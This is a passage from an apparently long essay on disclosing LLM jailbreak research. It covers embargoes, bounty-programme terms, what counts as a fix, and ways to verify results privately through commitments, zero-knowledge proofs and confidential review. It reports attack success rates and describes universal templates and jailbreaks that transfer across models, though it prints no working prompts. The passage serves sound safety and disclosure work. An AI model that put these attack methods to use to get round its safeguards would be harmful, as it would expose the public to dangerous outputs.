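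Claude Opus 3 is the one exception so far. Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it remains available to paying users of Anthropic's chat service and to developers who request access. Anthropic intends to grant these requests liberally, but does not promise the same for its other models. Its programme for outside researchers offers free credits for safety work but no access to models that are not public.

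A few weeks of access to a retired model, for a named researcher with a fixed set of prompts, would be enough to settle most disputes about a published jailbreak figure, without cheap, permanent access for everyone. None of the three companies offers such short-term access as a standard service.

### Repeatable tests on open-weight models

Readers can keep the exact version of an open-weight model that a paper tested and control its settings. Controlling settings is becoming harder on commercial services, even for live models. Anthropic's latest interface no longer accepts temperature, the setting that controls how much an answer varies from one try to the next, and Google deprecated its equivalent in July 2026. A paper may therefore report a temperature that readers can no longer choose.

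One rerun is not enough to check a result, even with the same settings. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), researchers generated and scored ten answers to each prompt. Most prompts got the same score every time, but for nearly one in five the score ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. If a reader runs a prompt once and it fails where a paper reports success, the difference may be due entirely to chance. Authors should therefore report how many answers they generated per prompt, and readers should generate at least as many.

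The drawback is that the attack keeps working for as long as others can repeat the test. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI in May. The model refused every harmful request when they asked directly, but three fairly simple attacks, which took a person about 15, 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded on at least 99.6% of requests overall. The quickest was a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked unchanged on the new model. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

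The usual argument for publishing attacks on open-weight models is that developers can train the next version to resist them. DeepSeek had that chance here, with a public prompt for its own earlier model, and the weakness remained. This is only one case, and other developers may do better. Kimi K3 resisted the unreleased prompt far better than Kimi K2.5 had. But authors can't count on the next version being fixed, and a fix wouldn't protect people still running the old one, including businesses that have built products on it and may not follow jailbreak research.

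FAR.AI says it reports weaknesses to the developer when the developer can patch them, and shares unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community. This makes sense for released copies of open-weight models, because the developer can't repair them even if publication is delayed. The people running those copies can add their own filters or switch to another model. They need to know that the safeguards fail and how easily, but they don't need the exact prompts. Struppek and colleagues give them this information, along with a short description of each attack.

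Struppek and colleagues omit some details that someone checking their results would want, such as the number of test requests and the judge they used. They also ran the attacks through DeepSeek's own service, where DeepSeek could add a filter at any time. Anyone repeating the test should use a downloaded copy of the model, which will not change.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro already has a public jailbreak that works every time, so publishing another one for that model adds almost nothing. The unreleased prompt works just as reliably on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but publishing it would be a mistake because it also works on commercial models that are harder to break. Authors should decide whether to publish a prompt based on the best-defended model it works on, whichever model appears in the paper.

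A team that wants readers to be able to check its main result could demonstrate the attack on an open-weight model that public jailbreaks already defeat, and confirm that its own prompts fail on current commercial services. It can then publish the prompts in full without helping attackers much. If the prompts also work on the commercial services, the choice of target no longer limits the harm of publishing them, and the team has to withhold them or give the developers time to respond.

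## Notifying developers and delaying publication

Under an embargo, researchers tell the developer about a jailbreak and delay publishing their paper for an agreed period. They hope the attack will have stopped working by then, so they can publish the prompts without helping attackers. The practice comes from software security, which has rules for it that jailbreak reporting mostly lacks.

### The software-security model

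The CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute, has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. Someone who finds a flaw reports it, the centre contacts every affected company, the companies prepare fixes, and the centre then publishes an advisory. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), researchers traditionally accepted an embargo of a few months but could still warn other affected parties in private, and no company could suppress a finding indefinitely.

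This works largely because the deadline runs whether or not the company cooperates. Anthropic sets such deadlines for flaws it finds in other people's software. If attackers are already using a flaw, it aims for disclosure within seven days, and it may allow seven more if the maintainer is working on a fix and asks for time. If a maintainer does not reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the matter to an outside body.

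HackerOne, a platform that runs reporting programmes for companies, gives them more time in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*. A researcher may publish if the company has not answered a formal request after 180 days, despite a reminder at least every 30 days. A programme's own policy can remove this right, and a company can also keep the report private by refusing the request.

### Whom to notify

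Researchers should notify every developer whose model the attack works on, and preferably the makers of similar models, because jailbreaks often transfer. Some researchers don't notify anyone. Owiredu-Ashley, for example, got past the safeguards of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models but told none of the companies before publishing, arguing that the attacks used well-known kinds of framing and revealed no new technical weakness.

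This is hard to reconcile with the decision to withhold the prompts. If the exact wording would help attackers enough to justify withholding it, it would help the developers too. There were only five prompts to send, and three of the four successful conversations got full compliance on the first message. A known type of attack may need no embargo, but developers can still use working examples of it.

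Researchers often have difficulty finding someone to report a jailbreak to. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Jailbreaks were in scope 27% of the time, compared with 71% for prompt injection and 90% for model extraction. The 27% must be a share of the policies that take a position on jailbreaks, since so few mention AI. The sample includes many makers of apps and data tools, so it doesn't show how the leading developers behave.

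Barton-Cooper and Gleave looked at those companies in August 2026. The table combines their account with what Anthropic and OpenAI have published about their own programmes.

| Developer | Where to send a jailbreak | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hacking | A public programme for Claude Fable 5, without payment | No confidentiality agreement; researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing, and may tell other developers |
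| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A bounty programme, by application | Confidentiality agreement; no disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, biology | A private bounty programme, by application | Confidentiality agreement; $50,000 for a universal jailbreak |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form inside the product | No promise of action |
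| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | A general safety email address | None stated |
| Meta | No programme that accepts jailbreaks | None |

Anthropic opened the hacking programme after the US government suspended access to Fable 5 over an alleged jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that outside pressure, rather than the severity of the risk, explains why the hacking programme is more open than the weapons programme. This is plausible, although Anthropic might argue that a leaked weapons jailbreak would do more harm than a leaked hacking one. That would be a good reason to restrict the prompts, but not to stop a researcher from saying, after a fix, that a jailbreak had existed.

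### Confidentiality agreements without an end date

The confidentiality agreements that bounty programmes require may not end when an embargo does. Anthropic's weapons-related bounty programme forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without express consent. The agreement for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, doubled the top reward to $50,000 and kept the requirement to sign.

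The GPT-5.5 programme promised its full reward only to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all five biology questions, and any other reward was at OpenAI's discretion. A participant who signed the agreement could therefore find a serious weakness, earn nothing and still be unable to publish it. It is also unclear whether a participant may report the same jailbreak to a second company whose model it defeats. If not, the agreement could prevent that company from learning about an attack it could stop.

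Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that premature publication is dangerous, and they would let agreements keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. They want researchers to be free to describe their work at a high level once the developer has fixed the problem or a reasonable period has passed, and to be able to tell governments and other affected developers. These terms would reduce safety very little, and their main effect would be to stop developers from hiding that a safeguard had failed.

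They also complain that developers grade the reports themselves, often by criteria the researcher never sees. A company that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to call a finding minor. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and reports that even with his organisation, companies dispute severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Both authors have had frustrating experiences, and nobody has compared companies' grades with those of independent experts, so the extent of under-grading is unknown.

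Anthropic has published a draft scale for jailbreaks used for hacking, which would make grading easier to check. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily an attacker could obtain it. On the last measure, a public jailbreak gets the highest score and one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential gets zero.

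Counting public exposure toward a jailbreak's severity makes sense as an estimate of present danger, but a researcher who keeps a finding private may see it graded as less serious than if it had appeared on social media, and a lower grade may mean a slower response. A developer could avoid this by recording two scores, one for the finding as it stands and one for what would happen if it leaked.

### Google's objection

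Google doubts that disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, its position is that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples.

Evidence is mixed on whether developers can patch a jailbreak quickly. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Anthropic's new filter blocks the technique that led to Fable 5's suspension in over 99% of cases, and the model was back by 1 July. However, Davies and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute developed an automated attack that they don't expect companies to be able to patch quickly.

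Cost would be a better argument for Google than the one it gives. Universal jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro are so cheap to find that Google would receive a very large number of them if it paid OpenAI's rates for each one. But this is only an argument against large payments, and Anthropic's hacking programme pays nothing.

The claim that fixes take a long time is an argument against a short deadline, not against giving researchers somewhere to send Google their evidence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the existing tools and found that the feedback button lets a user label an answer as unsafe, but not describe the method, receive an acknowledgement or follow what happens next. Someone with a template that works on hundreds of weapons questions could report only one answer at a time.

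### What to send

The developer needs enough information to reproduce the attack without asking for more. For most jailbreaks, this means the exact prompts, the model version and settings, the dates, the number of tries, the judge and a short explanation of why the researchers think the attack works. If a program produced the prompts, the developer also needs the program or a good description of it, because otherwise it can only block the examples.

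The first message to a developer should give a planned publication date, say which parts the researchers intend to publish and list the other developers they have told. It should also ask for permission to retest the model after a fix. Testing for harmful answers breaks most developers' terms of use, so researchers who retest without permission could lose the account they need to check the fix. Legal protection for security researchers may not extend to jailbreaks.

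Harmful model outputs need more care than prompts. Authors shouldn't email a working synthesis route to an address they know nothing about. They can blur the dangerous steps, as the researcher behind the "REDACTED" labels did when sending screenshots to xAI. They can offer the rest once the company has named a contact and a secure way to send it.

Benchmarks are an exception to the advice to give developers the exact prompts. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should learn in general terms how a safeguard fails, while the test prompts stay private. A developer that trained on the prompts could raise its score without making its model more resistant overall. This is reasonable for a benchmark, which has to reuse its prompts. Researchers reporting a single attack don't need to reuse theirs, and the developer loses more if they withhold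 them.

### What counts as a fix

In software, a fix is usually a change to the code. A developer that says it has fixed a jailbreak may have done any of four things, which protect people to very different degrees.

A developer's quickest fix is to block the jailbreak prompt. This can take effect within hours and stops people who copy the text, but a reworded version may still get through.

Adding or retraining a filter can guard against a whole jailbreak technique, but it also blocks some harmless requests from ordinary users. Anthropic says its hacking filter blocks a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests, which it made wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Even a filter that stops 99% of attempts may eventually let a persistent attacker through, so filters work best when the developer also notices the attempts that succeed.

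Retraining the model takes longer and often reaches users only with the next release, but it can produce more general resistance. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, resisted the unreleased "REDACTED" prompt much better than Kimi K2.5, and called it a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of its recorded reasoning. No one outside Moonshot knows whether the improvement came from a report about this prompt or from better training in general.

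Finally, a developer can watch accounts and ban those that behave suspiciously. This may be the most useful response to an attack like the one from the UK AI Security Institute, which needs hundreds of thousands of queries. It is also the hardest for an outsider to recognise, because the finished prompt may work as before for a researcher whose account the company has exempted from bans.

Authors should therefore ask the developer which of these it has done and report the answer, because readers learn very little from "The company has fixed the issue."

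### How long to wait

A simple model shows when waiting helps. Let $T$ be the number of days between notifying the developer and publishing, and $F$ the number of days the developer takes to stop the attack. People who learn the attack from the paper can then use it for

$$E = \max(0,\; F - T)$$

days. If a company takes 30 days to block a prompt and the authors wait 42, as the UK AI Security Institute roughly did, then $E$ is zero. If the company needs a year to defend against a general method, the same wait reduces 365 days of exposure to 323. For copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, $F$ is infinite, so a delay moves the start of the exposure but never shortens it.

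Authors can set different release dates for different artifacts, depending on whether a developer can fix the weakness. Publishing a prompt does little harm once the company has blocked it. The method behind it can produce new prompts, so authors may have to redact it however long they wait. No fix can reach existing copies of an open-weight model, so authors can reasonably publish a weakness in one at once, without the prompts. The things Maple and colleagues would weigh before release likewise include whether a developer can patch the weakness, how severe it is and how easily it transfers to other models.

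In the model, nobody else finds the attack in the meantime, and the developer's speed is fixed. If others are likely to find the attack soon, a long embargo mostly keeps the public uninformed, as Halvar Flake argued about the DNS flaw. A firm publication date may also make a company work faster.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) submitted *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* before their disclosure process with developers had finished. Their program, UNIATTACK, combines features of known jailbreaks into new templates. They sent technical reports to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026, and the paper they submitted while that process was under way links to their code and a library of finished templates. They reported success rates of 96.9% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 98.7% on DeepSeek-V3.2 and 35.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, usually with a single message.

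Wang and colleagues call the templates "desensitized" because a placeholder replaces each harmful request. The request is the part attackers need least, and a template with a gap for any question is the most convenient form of a universal jailbreak. Wang and colleagues also encrypted the models' answers, which reduces the spread of harmful text but doesn't affect the attack.

Wang and colleagues argue for openness on the grounds that defenders have to see how the features combine. That might justify publishing the method promptly, because a short delay would not have given the companies time to defend against every combination. But it doesn't justify their early release of the templates. Waiting would have helped most there, since the companies could have started blocking the templates within weeks. Wang and colleagues also don't say what the companies replied or when the process would end.

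When several developers are affected, each has its own $F$. An embargo long enough for the fastest leaves slower ones exposed, and if one never acts, no embargo is long enough to allow full publication.

### Confirming the fix

The developer should first confirm that it could reproduce the attack, as both companies did for the UK AI Security Institute. Without that confirmation, a later failure of the prompt is weak evidence of a fix, since the company may have tested the wrong model or changed something unrelated.

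The authors can then rerun the original prompts on the public service, generating as many answers per prompt as in the first test. If they have permission, they should also try reworded prompts and new ones made with the same method. As an extra check, they can put a harmless question into the same template. If the service rejects that too, the developer has probably blocked the template. If it answers the harmless question but refuses the harmful one, the safeguard is more likely to be reacting to the content, which makes it harder to get around by rewording.

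These tests cover only one model on one day. A later update or a new model can bring the weakness back, so researchers should repeat the tests shortly before publication and give the test date in the paper.

Developers can make this much easier by replying to researchers. The researcher behind the "REDACTED" labels sent the jailbreak to xAI's safety address in October 2025 and, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, received only an automated response. When Grok later resisted the prompt, a label for biological risk often appeared in its visible reasoning just before a refusal, but xAI has not confirmed that the report led to the change. Without that confirmation, a researcher can't tell whether the developer fixed the vulnerability during the embargo or the prompt is failing for some other reason that might not last.

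### When nobody answers

That researcher's case is the most complete record of what happens when reporting channels fail. In September 2025, about three days of testing showed that the jailbreak worked on three of the four leading models tried. The researcher began contacting the developers that month through official and informal channels, and about a year later published the success rates and a redacted description. By then, some developers had fixed the weakness, while others had released new models that were still vulnerable.

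Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies may not respond to reports because they fear lawsuits, since a written record of a known risk could help someone who later sues them. This is possible, but they offer no direct evidence that a company has ignored a report for this reason. An unanswered email is also a written record, and arguably more damaging than a reply.

They would prefer an independent clearinghouse to take over much of this work. A researcher would report once, and the organisation would grade the finding, tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, set a limited embargo, and later publish how long each company took to respond. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities took a first step by releasing FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. The tool is at an early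 stage and works only if developers choose to respond.

A clearinghouse would solve the problem of contradictory agreements and give independent researchers some standing. But it would also hold working jailbreaks for most leading models in one place, making it an attractive target for theft. It could reduce that risk by deleting prompts once the affected developers have confirmed receipt, though it could not then settle later disputes about whether a fix worked.

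Until such a body is running, a researcher who gets no reply can send two or three dated reminders, contact a specific employee, and then approach a government AI safety institute or the CERT Coordination Center. If the company never replies, HackerOne's 180 days is a generous maximum wait before publishing. A much shorter wait makes sense if there are signs that criminals already have the attack.

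Software security is a poor guide to what jailbreak researchers should publish at the deadline. Releasing the full details of an unpatched software flaw can be defensible because the people at risk are the software's users, who can stop using it or protect themselves in other ways. A weapons jailbreak mostly endangers people who do not use the chatbot, and they cannot use the prompt to protect themselves. Publishing it would put pressure on the company by exposing those people to more risk.

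Authors can put pressure on a developer without publishing the prompt. They can name the company, list the dates on which they wrote to it, describe how severe the model's answers were and give the success rate on the current model. This points attackers towards a weak target, which the researcher behind the "REDACTED" labels counted as a real drawback. But it also gives customers, journalists and regulators something to act on, and attackers still have to find the prompt themselves.

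## Letting others check a result that is not published in full

Some evidence stays private after an embargo ends, because the prompt still works somewhere or because no fix can reach the model. Readers then need a reason to believe the result other than the authors' word, and sometimes they don't get one. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but neither company published evidence. Both are moving their own systems to newer cryptography years early, which makes the claim easier to believe but doesn't show how serious the weaknesses are.

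Jailbreak researchers can do better without printing a working prompt. The table gives the main methods.

| Method | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The affected developer repeats the attack | The prompts worked on the developer's own system | The success rate, unless the developer repeats the whole test |
| An independent body repeats the attack | The prompts worked for someone with no product to protect | Whether the authors handed over every prompt they tried |
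| A reviewer reads the evidence in confidence | The records match the paper | Whether the records are genuine |
| A trusted party runs its own test with secret prompts | How models compare on prompts their developers have not seen | Whether the prompts and the judge are any good |
| The authors release scores without the text | The arithmetic is right | Whether each score is right |
| The authors publish a commitment | The file has not changed since that day | Whether the file is true or complete |
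| The authors publish a zero-knowledge proof | One exact statement about hidden data is true | Everything outside that statement |

### Repetition and confidential review

A developer gains little by confirming that an attack defeats its own product, so its confirmation is credible. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, confirmed the UK AI Security Institute's attack on their classifiers. A developer's failure to reproduce an attack is weaker evidence, because the developer may have changed a filter since the authors' tests and has little reason to try hard. Authors can ask the developer for a short statement with the model version, the date, how many prompts it ran and how many worked. Without the prompt counts, the statement shows that the attack works but not whether the paper's success rate is right.

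An independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, can publish its own success rate by testing the jailbreak itself. It should score the answers with its own judge or with people, because using the authors' judge would repeat their scoring errors and seem to confirm them. It can test only the prompts it receives, so a team that tried 200 prompts and handed over the best 20 would still pass.

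Reading an archive in confidence is a weaker check than running the attack. A reviewer can catch miscounted successes, or vague answers that the judge marked as harmful, but can't tell whether someone invented the answers.

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark, by Maple and colleagues, recommends confidential appendices, secure evidence stores and third-party verification. Maple and colleagues keep their full records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. They report one review, which covered the attack code. They identify the reviewer only as a member organisation, so readers can't tell whether it makes any of the tested models.

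### A test with secret prompts

For the benchmark's October 2026 release, Maple and colleagues took 264 harmful requests and sent each one to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They keep the rewritten prompts secret to limit misuse and to stop developers from training on them.

This kind of secrecy is hard to maintain because a prompt stops being secret once it reaches the server of the company being tested. Partly for this reason, the first full release covers only open-weight models. The original 264 requests come from a public practice set, so only their jailbroken versions are secret.

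Their rules sort the material into three groups:

- **Public:** each model's overall grades and the drop in its safety under attack; results by type of harm and by category of attack, pooled across all eight models; the scoring rules; and the judge's measured error rates.
- **For authorised review only:** the specific attacks and their code, the rewritten prompts, the models' answers, the human labels, and the judge's component models and instructions.
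- **Held back for now:** each model's results by type of harm or category of attack.

Keeping a benchmark's judge secret guards against developers, who could tune a model to satisfy a known judge without making the model any safer. The secrecy may look excessive if attackers are the only concern, because scoring tools usually help other researchers much more than attackers.

Maple and colleagues treated every release as irreversible and weighed it by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. They also adopted a member organisation's suggestion to publish a model's results for a type of harm only with margins of error, but this release could not meet that rule. For weapons of mass destruction, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than pooled results. For child sexual exploitation, an equally sensitive subject, they expect to publish results for each model eventually,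 because child-safety experts told them that organisations responding to such abuse could use the figures. Researchers publishing ordinary jailbreak papers would also do well to ask who could use a figure, as well as who could misuse it.

In the benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked than when asked plainly, yet Struppek and colleagues had broken the same model almost every time with fairly simple attacks. The benchmark's attacks may be weaker. Maple and colleagues suggest other possible reasons for such results. The model may not have understood the rewritten requests, it may have recognised them as jailbreaks, or the judge may have failed to decode disguised answers. Someone with the prompts and answers could probably find the reason quickly, but outsiders can't.

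### Scores without the text

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, October 2026) reports scores for AI agents asked to attack or repair software in five test environments, some containing real flaws that the software's makers had not yet fixed. The researchers released the anonymised outcomes, the scripts that turn them into tables and a list of file hashes. They withheld the software, the attack instructions, the repairs and the agents' logs, and labelled the environments with letters instead of names.

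Readers can therefore check that the five printed differences average to the reported −0.164, with repair scoring higher than attack in two environments and lower in three. But they can't rerun any of the tests. In two environments every repair scored zero on average, which could mean that the repairs failed or that the grading was too strict.

Heldt and colleagues reduced this problem by using graders with fixed rules instead of AI judges. They also tested the 41 checks for one task on known cases. Three security checks correctly distinguished the flawed software from a repaired version. Seven other checks passed a version that did not work at all, although a separate control rejected it. The result is mixed, but readers learn more from it than from a general assurance that the graders were reliable.

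Jailbreak researchers can copy most of this. They can release a table with one row per attempt, giving an ID number for the request, the model, the date and each judge's verdict, but no text. Anyone can then recompute the attack success rate and see how often the judges disagreed. Researchers can also test the judges on answers whose correct verdict is obvious, such as a plain refusal or an answer that only translates the question, and report the mistakes. Fixed-rule grading is harder to copy because a program can test whether an attack on software works but not whether advice about making a poison would.

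### Publishing a commitment

A commitment lets authors prove later that a private file is the one they had when they published. The steps are:

1. Put the prompts, answers, verdicts and logs into one file, the archive $A$, and stop editing it.
2. Have a computer generate a random value $r$ of 256 bits, and store it with the archive.
3. Join the two and run them through SHA-256, a public function that turns any file into a 256-bit code: $c = \text{SHA-256}(r \,\|\, A)$, where $\|$ means "followed by".
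4. Print $c$, which is 64 characters long, in the paper.
5. When a reviewer gets access, hand over $r$ and $A$. The reviewer repeats the calculation and compares the result with the printed code.

Changing one comma in the archive produces a completely different code, and finding two files with the same code would take about $2^{128}$ attempts, more than any computer can make. A matching code therefore shows that the file is unchanged. Without the random value, outsiders could test guesses about what the archive contains. If it held only one short prompt, for example, anyone could run public jailbreaks through SHA-256 and look for a match.

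Suppose a team runs its test five times and gets success rates of 40%, 42%, 45%, 47% and 71%. It deletes the four lower runs, archives the last one and publishes the file's hash. A year later, a reviewer computes the same hash from the archived file, which is unchanged but still misleading. The hash would also match if the team had written the models' answers itself.

Authors can make it harder to report only favourable results by publishing two cryptographic hashes. The first, published before the test, covers the prompts, the model, the number of tries and the judge's instructions. The second, published afterwards, covers the complete logs, so that a reviewer can check that every planned query has a result. Authors could still run the test privately beforehand, but if they used a commercial service, the company would find the extra queries in its records if it agreed to look.

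Schwarz offers reviewers and affected developers a commitment for the restricted archive of *Unvalidated Trust*. The archive is worth protecting from later changes because it covers 50 or 100 attempts per model in each experiment, at least a fifth of them labelled by two people. Printing the commitment in the paper, where everyone could see it, would have taken one line and, with a random value mixed in, revealed nothing about the archive's contents.

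### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, by the security company Trail of Bits (2026), gives an example. A public program reads two secret numbers and prints their sum. Someone who runs it on 2 and 3 can produce a proof that the program ran correctly and printed 5. Anyone can check the proof, but nobody can tell from it whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

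Google's quantum computing group used the technique in March 2026. A large enough quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin and much of the internet. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimated that the attack would need a far smaller machine than people had thought. They withheld the attack's design, called a circuit, because the affected systems are hard to fix, but they worried that an unsupported estimate would look unscientific.

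They proved a statement about one step of the attack, which adds two points on the curve that Bitcoin uses. For one version of the design, the statement is that they have a circuit that gave the right answer on 9,024 test inputs, using at most 1,175 qubits (units of quantum memory) and 2.7 million Toffoli gates (the costly operations that largely determine the running time). Their public program reads the secret circuit and does the following:

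- It computes the circuit's SHA-256 code and publishes it, which commits the team to that circuit.
- It generates the test inputs from the circuit's own contents, so that the team could not choose easy ones.
- It simulates the circuit on every input, counts the operations, and fails if any answer is wrong or the circuit exceeds the stated limits.

If the circuit were wrong on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing would be at most

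$$(1-0.01)^{9024} \approx 2^{-130}$$

Readers can work out the rest of the gate count from the paper's formula. The full attack needs 28 such additions, each with some extra table look-ups, which comes to about 81 million Toffoli gates, within the claimed 90 million. The proof doesn't cover the claim that a machine could break a key in about nine minutes. That claim depends on assumptions about hardware nobody has built.

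The published hashes changed between the first and second versions of the paper, which could have looked suspicious. Babbush and colleagues explained that they first hashed the circuit as their program stored it and later hashed the circuit file itself. Anyone who publishes a commitment should state exactly which file it covers.

About two weeks after the announcement, Trail of Bits forged a proof of a better result, a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and Google's checking code accepted the proof. The circuit actually used about six million Toffoli gates. Google's program had not checked that each operation in the secret file was valid, so an invalid entry could make the program carry out an operation without counting it. The program also let a circuit erase a qubit in a way that a real quantum computer can't. Google fixed the program, and its original claims still held.

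Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs "aren't a magic wand that eliminates trust". Readers no longer had to trust Google's experts about the circuit, but they had to trust a program that contained mistakes. Outsiders found those mistakes because Google had published the program with good instructions. A proof that relied on a secret checking program would give readers very little assurance.

The secret lasted about two months. André Schrottenloher, a researcher at Inria in Rennes, then published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026), with a design that needed similar resources and slightly fewer Toffoli gates. Gidney, who was on the Google team, writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that Schrottenloher combined ideas from the team's earlier papers. Gidney now thinks "We should just publish openly". The announcement drew attention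 to the problem, and rivals learned from it that a solution existed. If working quantum computers existed, criminals would also learn from it whom to threaten.

These objections apply to any result announced without its method, with or without a proof. Gidney's conclusion is less convincing for jailbreaks, because nobody yet has a machine that can run the quantum circuits, while anyone can use a working jailbreak the day it is published.

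### Why chatbots are harder to prove things about

Google's program could simulate the secret circuit from start to finish. For a jailbreak, the equivalent claim would be "I know a prompt that makes this model give a forbidden answer", and the program would have to run both the model and the judge. Researchers can't run a commercial model themselves because the company keeps its parameters private, so they have only a saved conversation, which anyone could have faked.

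The provider would have to help. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic describes in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. A provider might accept that overhead to settle a dispute over a few answers, but probably not for a large test.

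Responses also vary randomly, so a researcher could prove that a prompt worked once and not mention that it failed 99 other times. To prove a success rate, the researcher would have to fix the prompts and the number of tries in advance and account for every result. Much as Google derived test inputs from the circuit, the provider could derive the randomness in each response from the researcher's published commitment. The researcher would then have to publish a new commitment for each new attempt at a lucky result. The proof would still show only that the judge called an answer harmful, and the judge could be wrong.

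For now, jailbreak researchers will get more from a good reviewer than from a zero-knowledge proof. With an open-weight model, a researcher could in principle produce the whole proof alone, but a trusted reviewer could rerun the prompts on the same model with far less computation and also read the answers.

### Errors that private evidence can hide

The judge is the likeliest source of hidden error. Maple and colleagues measured theirs against answers that people had labelled, and found that it passed 16.4% of harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as harmful. If $p$ is the true share of harmful answers, such a judge would flag

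$$0.836\,p + 0.379\,(1-p)$$

of all answers, which can never be less than 37.9%. Yet it flagged only 18.65% of answers in the benchmark's jailbreak tests. The error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. Perhaps the labelled answers were unusually hard to judge, while the full test contained many plain refusals. Only someone with the private records can find out, and until then nobody can use the error rates to correct the published results. Publishing them was still right, since otherwise no outsider would have noticed the problem.

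The labels may also be wrong. Nine people labelled a first batch of 40 answers and largely agreed on the final verdicts, but one person labelled the remaining 819.

Random variation is easier to report without releasing any text. Schwarz gives a 95% confidence interval for each main result. With 25 successes in 50 attempts, this kind of interval runs from about 37% to 63%, so a difference between two models with success rates of 45% and 55% may be due to chance. The interval accounts only for random variation. Maple and colleagues withheld their detailed results for each model partly because any margin of error they could calculate would have left out the judge's mistakes.

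Biased selection of data is the hardest error for outsiders to detect. Heldt and colleagues say they excluded 34 of their 288 run records without regard to the scores, but admit that they can't give the exact rules for when they stopped collecting data. A team that stopped when its results looked good could publish a similar table. After running their test, Maple and colleagues found that one of the eight models had also helped write the prompts for one attack, which their own rules forbid. They reported this and calculated that it could not have changed the model's grade. Because the attack code is private, no outsider could have caught the violation.

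Authors can let a reviewer check for some of these errors without handing over the whole archive. They compute a separate commitment for each attempt, using a different random value each time, and publish the full list of commitments. The reviewer then picks 59 attempts at random, and the authors reveal only those. If the reviewer finds no wrong verdicts among them, they can be 95% confident that the judge was wrong on fewer than 5% of all the listed attempts, because $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. The reviewer has to choose the sample because the authors could otherwise select only attempts with correct verdicts.

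## Choosing a combination and writing the release statement

Authors will usually do better to decide separately for each artifact, because prompts, code and logs differ in how much they help an attacker and how much readers need them. Authors tend instead to make one decision for a whole paper, such as releasing everything or keeping the attack private.

### Four questions for each artifact

1. What could a reader rebuild without this artifact, and how much time, money and skill would that take?
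2. Can the developers of the affected models stop the attack, and by when?
3. How much harm could someone do with the help it unlocks?
4. Which claim in the paper depends on it?

Authors can save time by starting with the paper's claims when deciding what to release. For example, a paper may claim that a new search program needs fewer queries than older ones. Readers need the code, the settings and the judge to test that claim, but not the 50 best prompts the program found. If an artifact would help attackers and no claim depends on it, the authors can withhold it without weakening the science. If the main claim depends on something dangerous, they can often support it with different evidence, by repeating the experiment on a harmless target or asking an independent body to run it.

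Authors should judge an artifact's harm by the most harmful request it works on, whether or not they tested that request. A reusable template that they tried only on phishing emails may also get a model to answer questions about nerve agents.

The time to rebuild and the time to fix belong in one estimate. As in the earlier model of an embargo, $T$ is the day of publication and $F$ the day the developer stops the attack. Let $R$ be the number of days someone would need to rebuild the artifact from the rest of the paper. If the authors publish the artifact, attackers can use it from day $T$. If they withhold it, attackers have it from day $T+R$. Both periods end on day $F$, so publishing the artifact adds

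$$\min\bigl(R,\ \max(0,\ F-T)\bigr)$$

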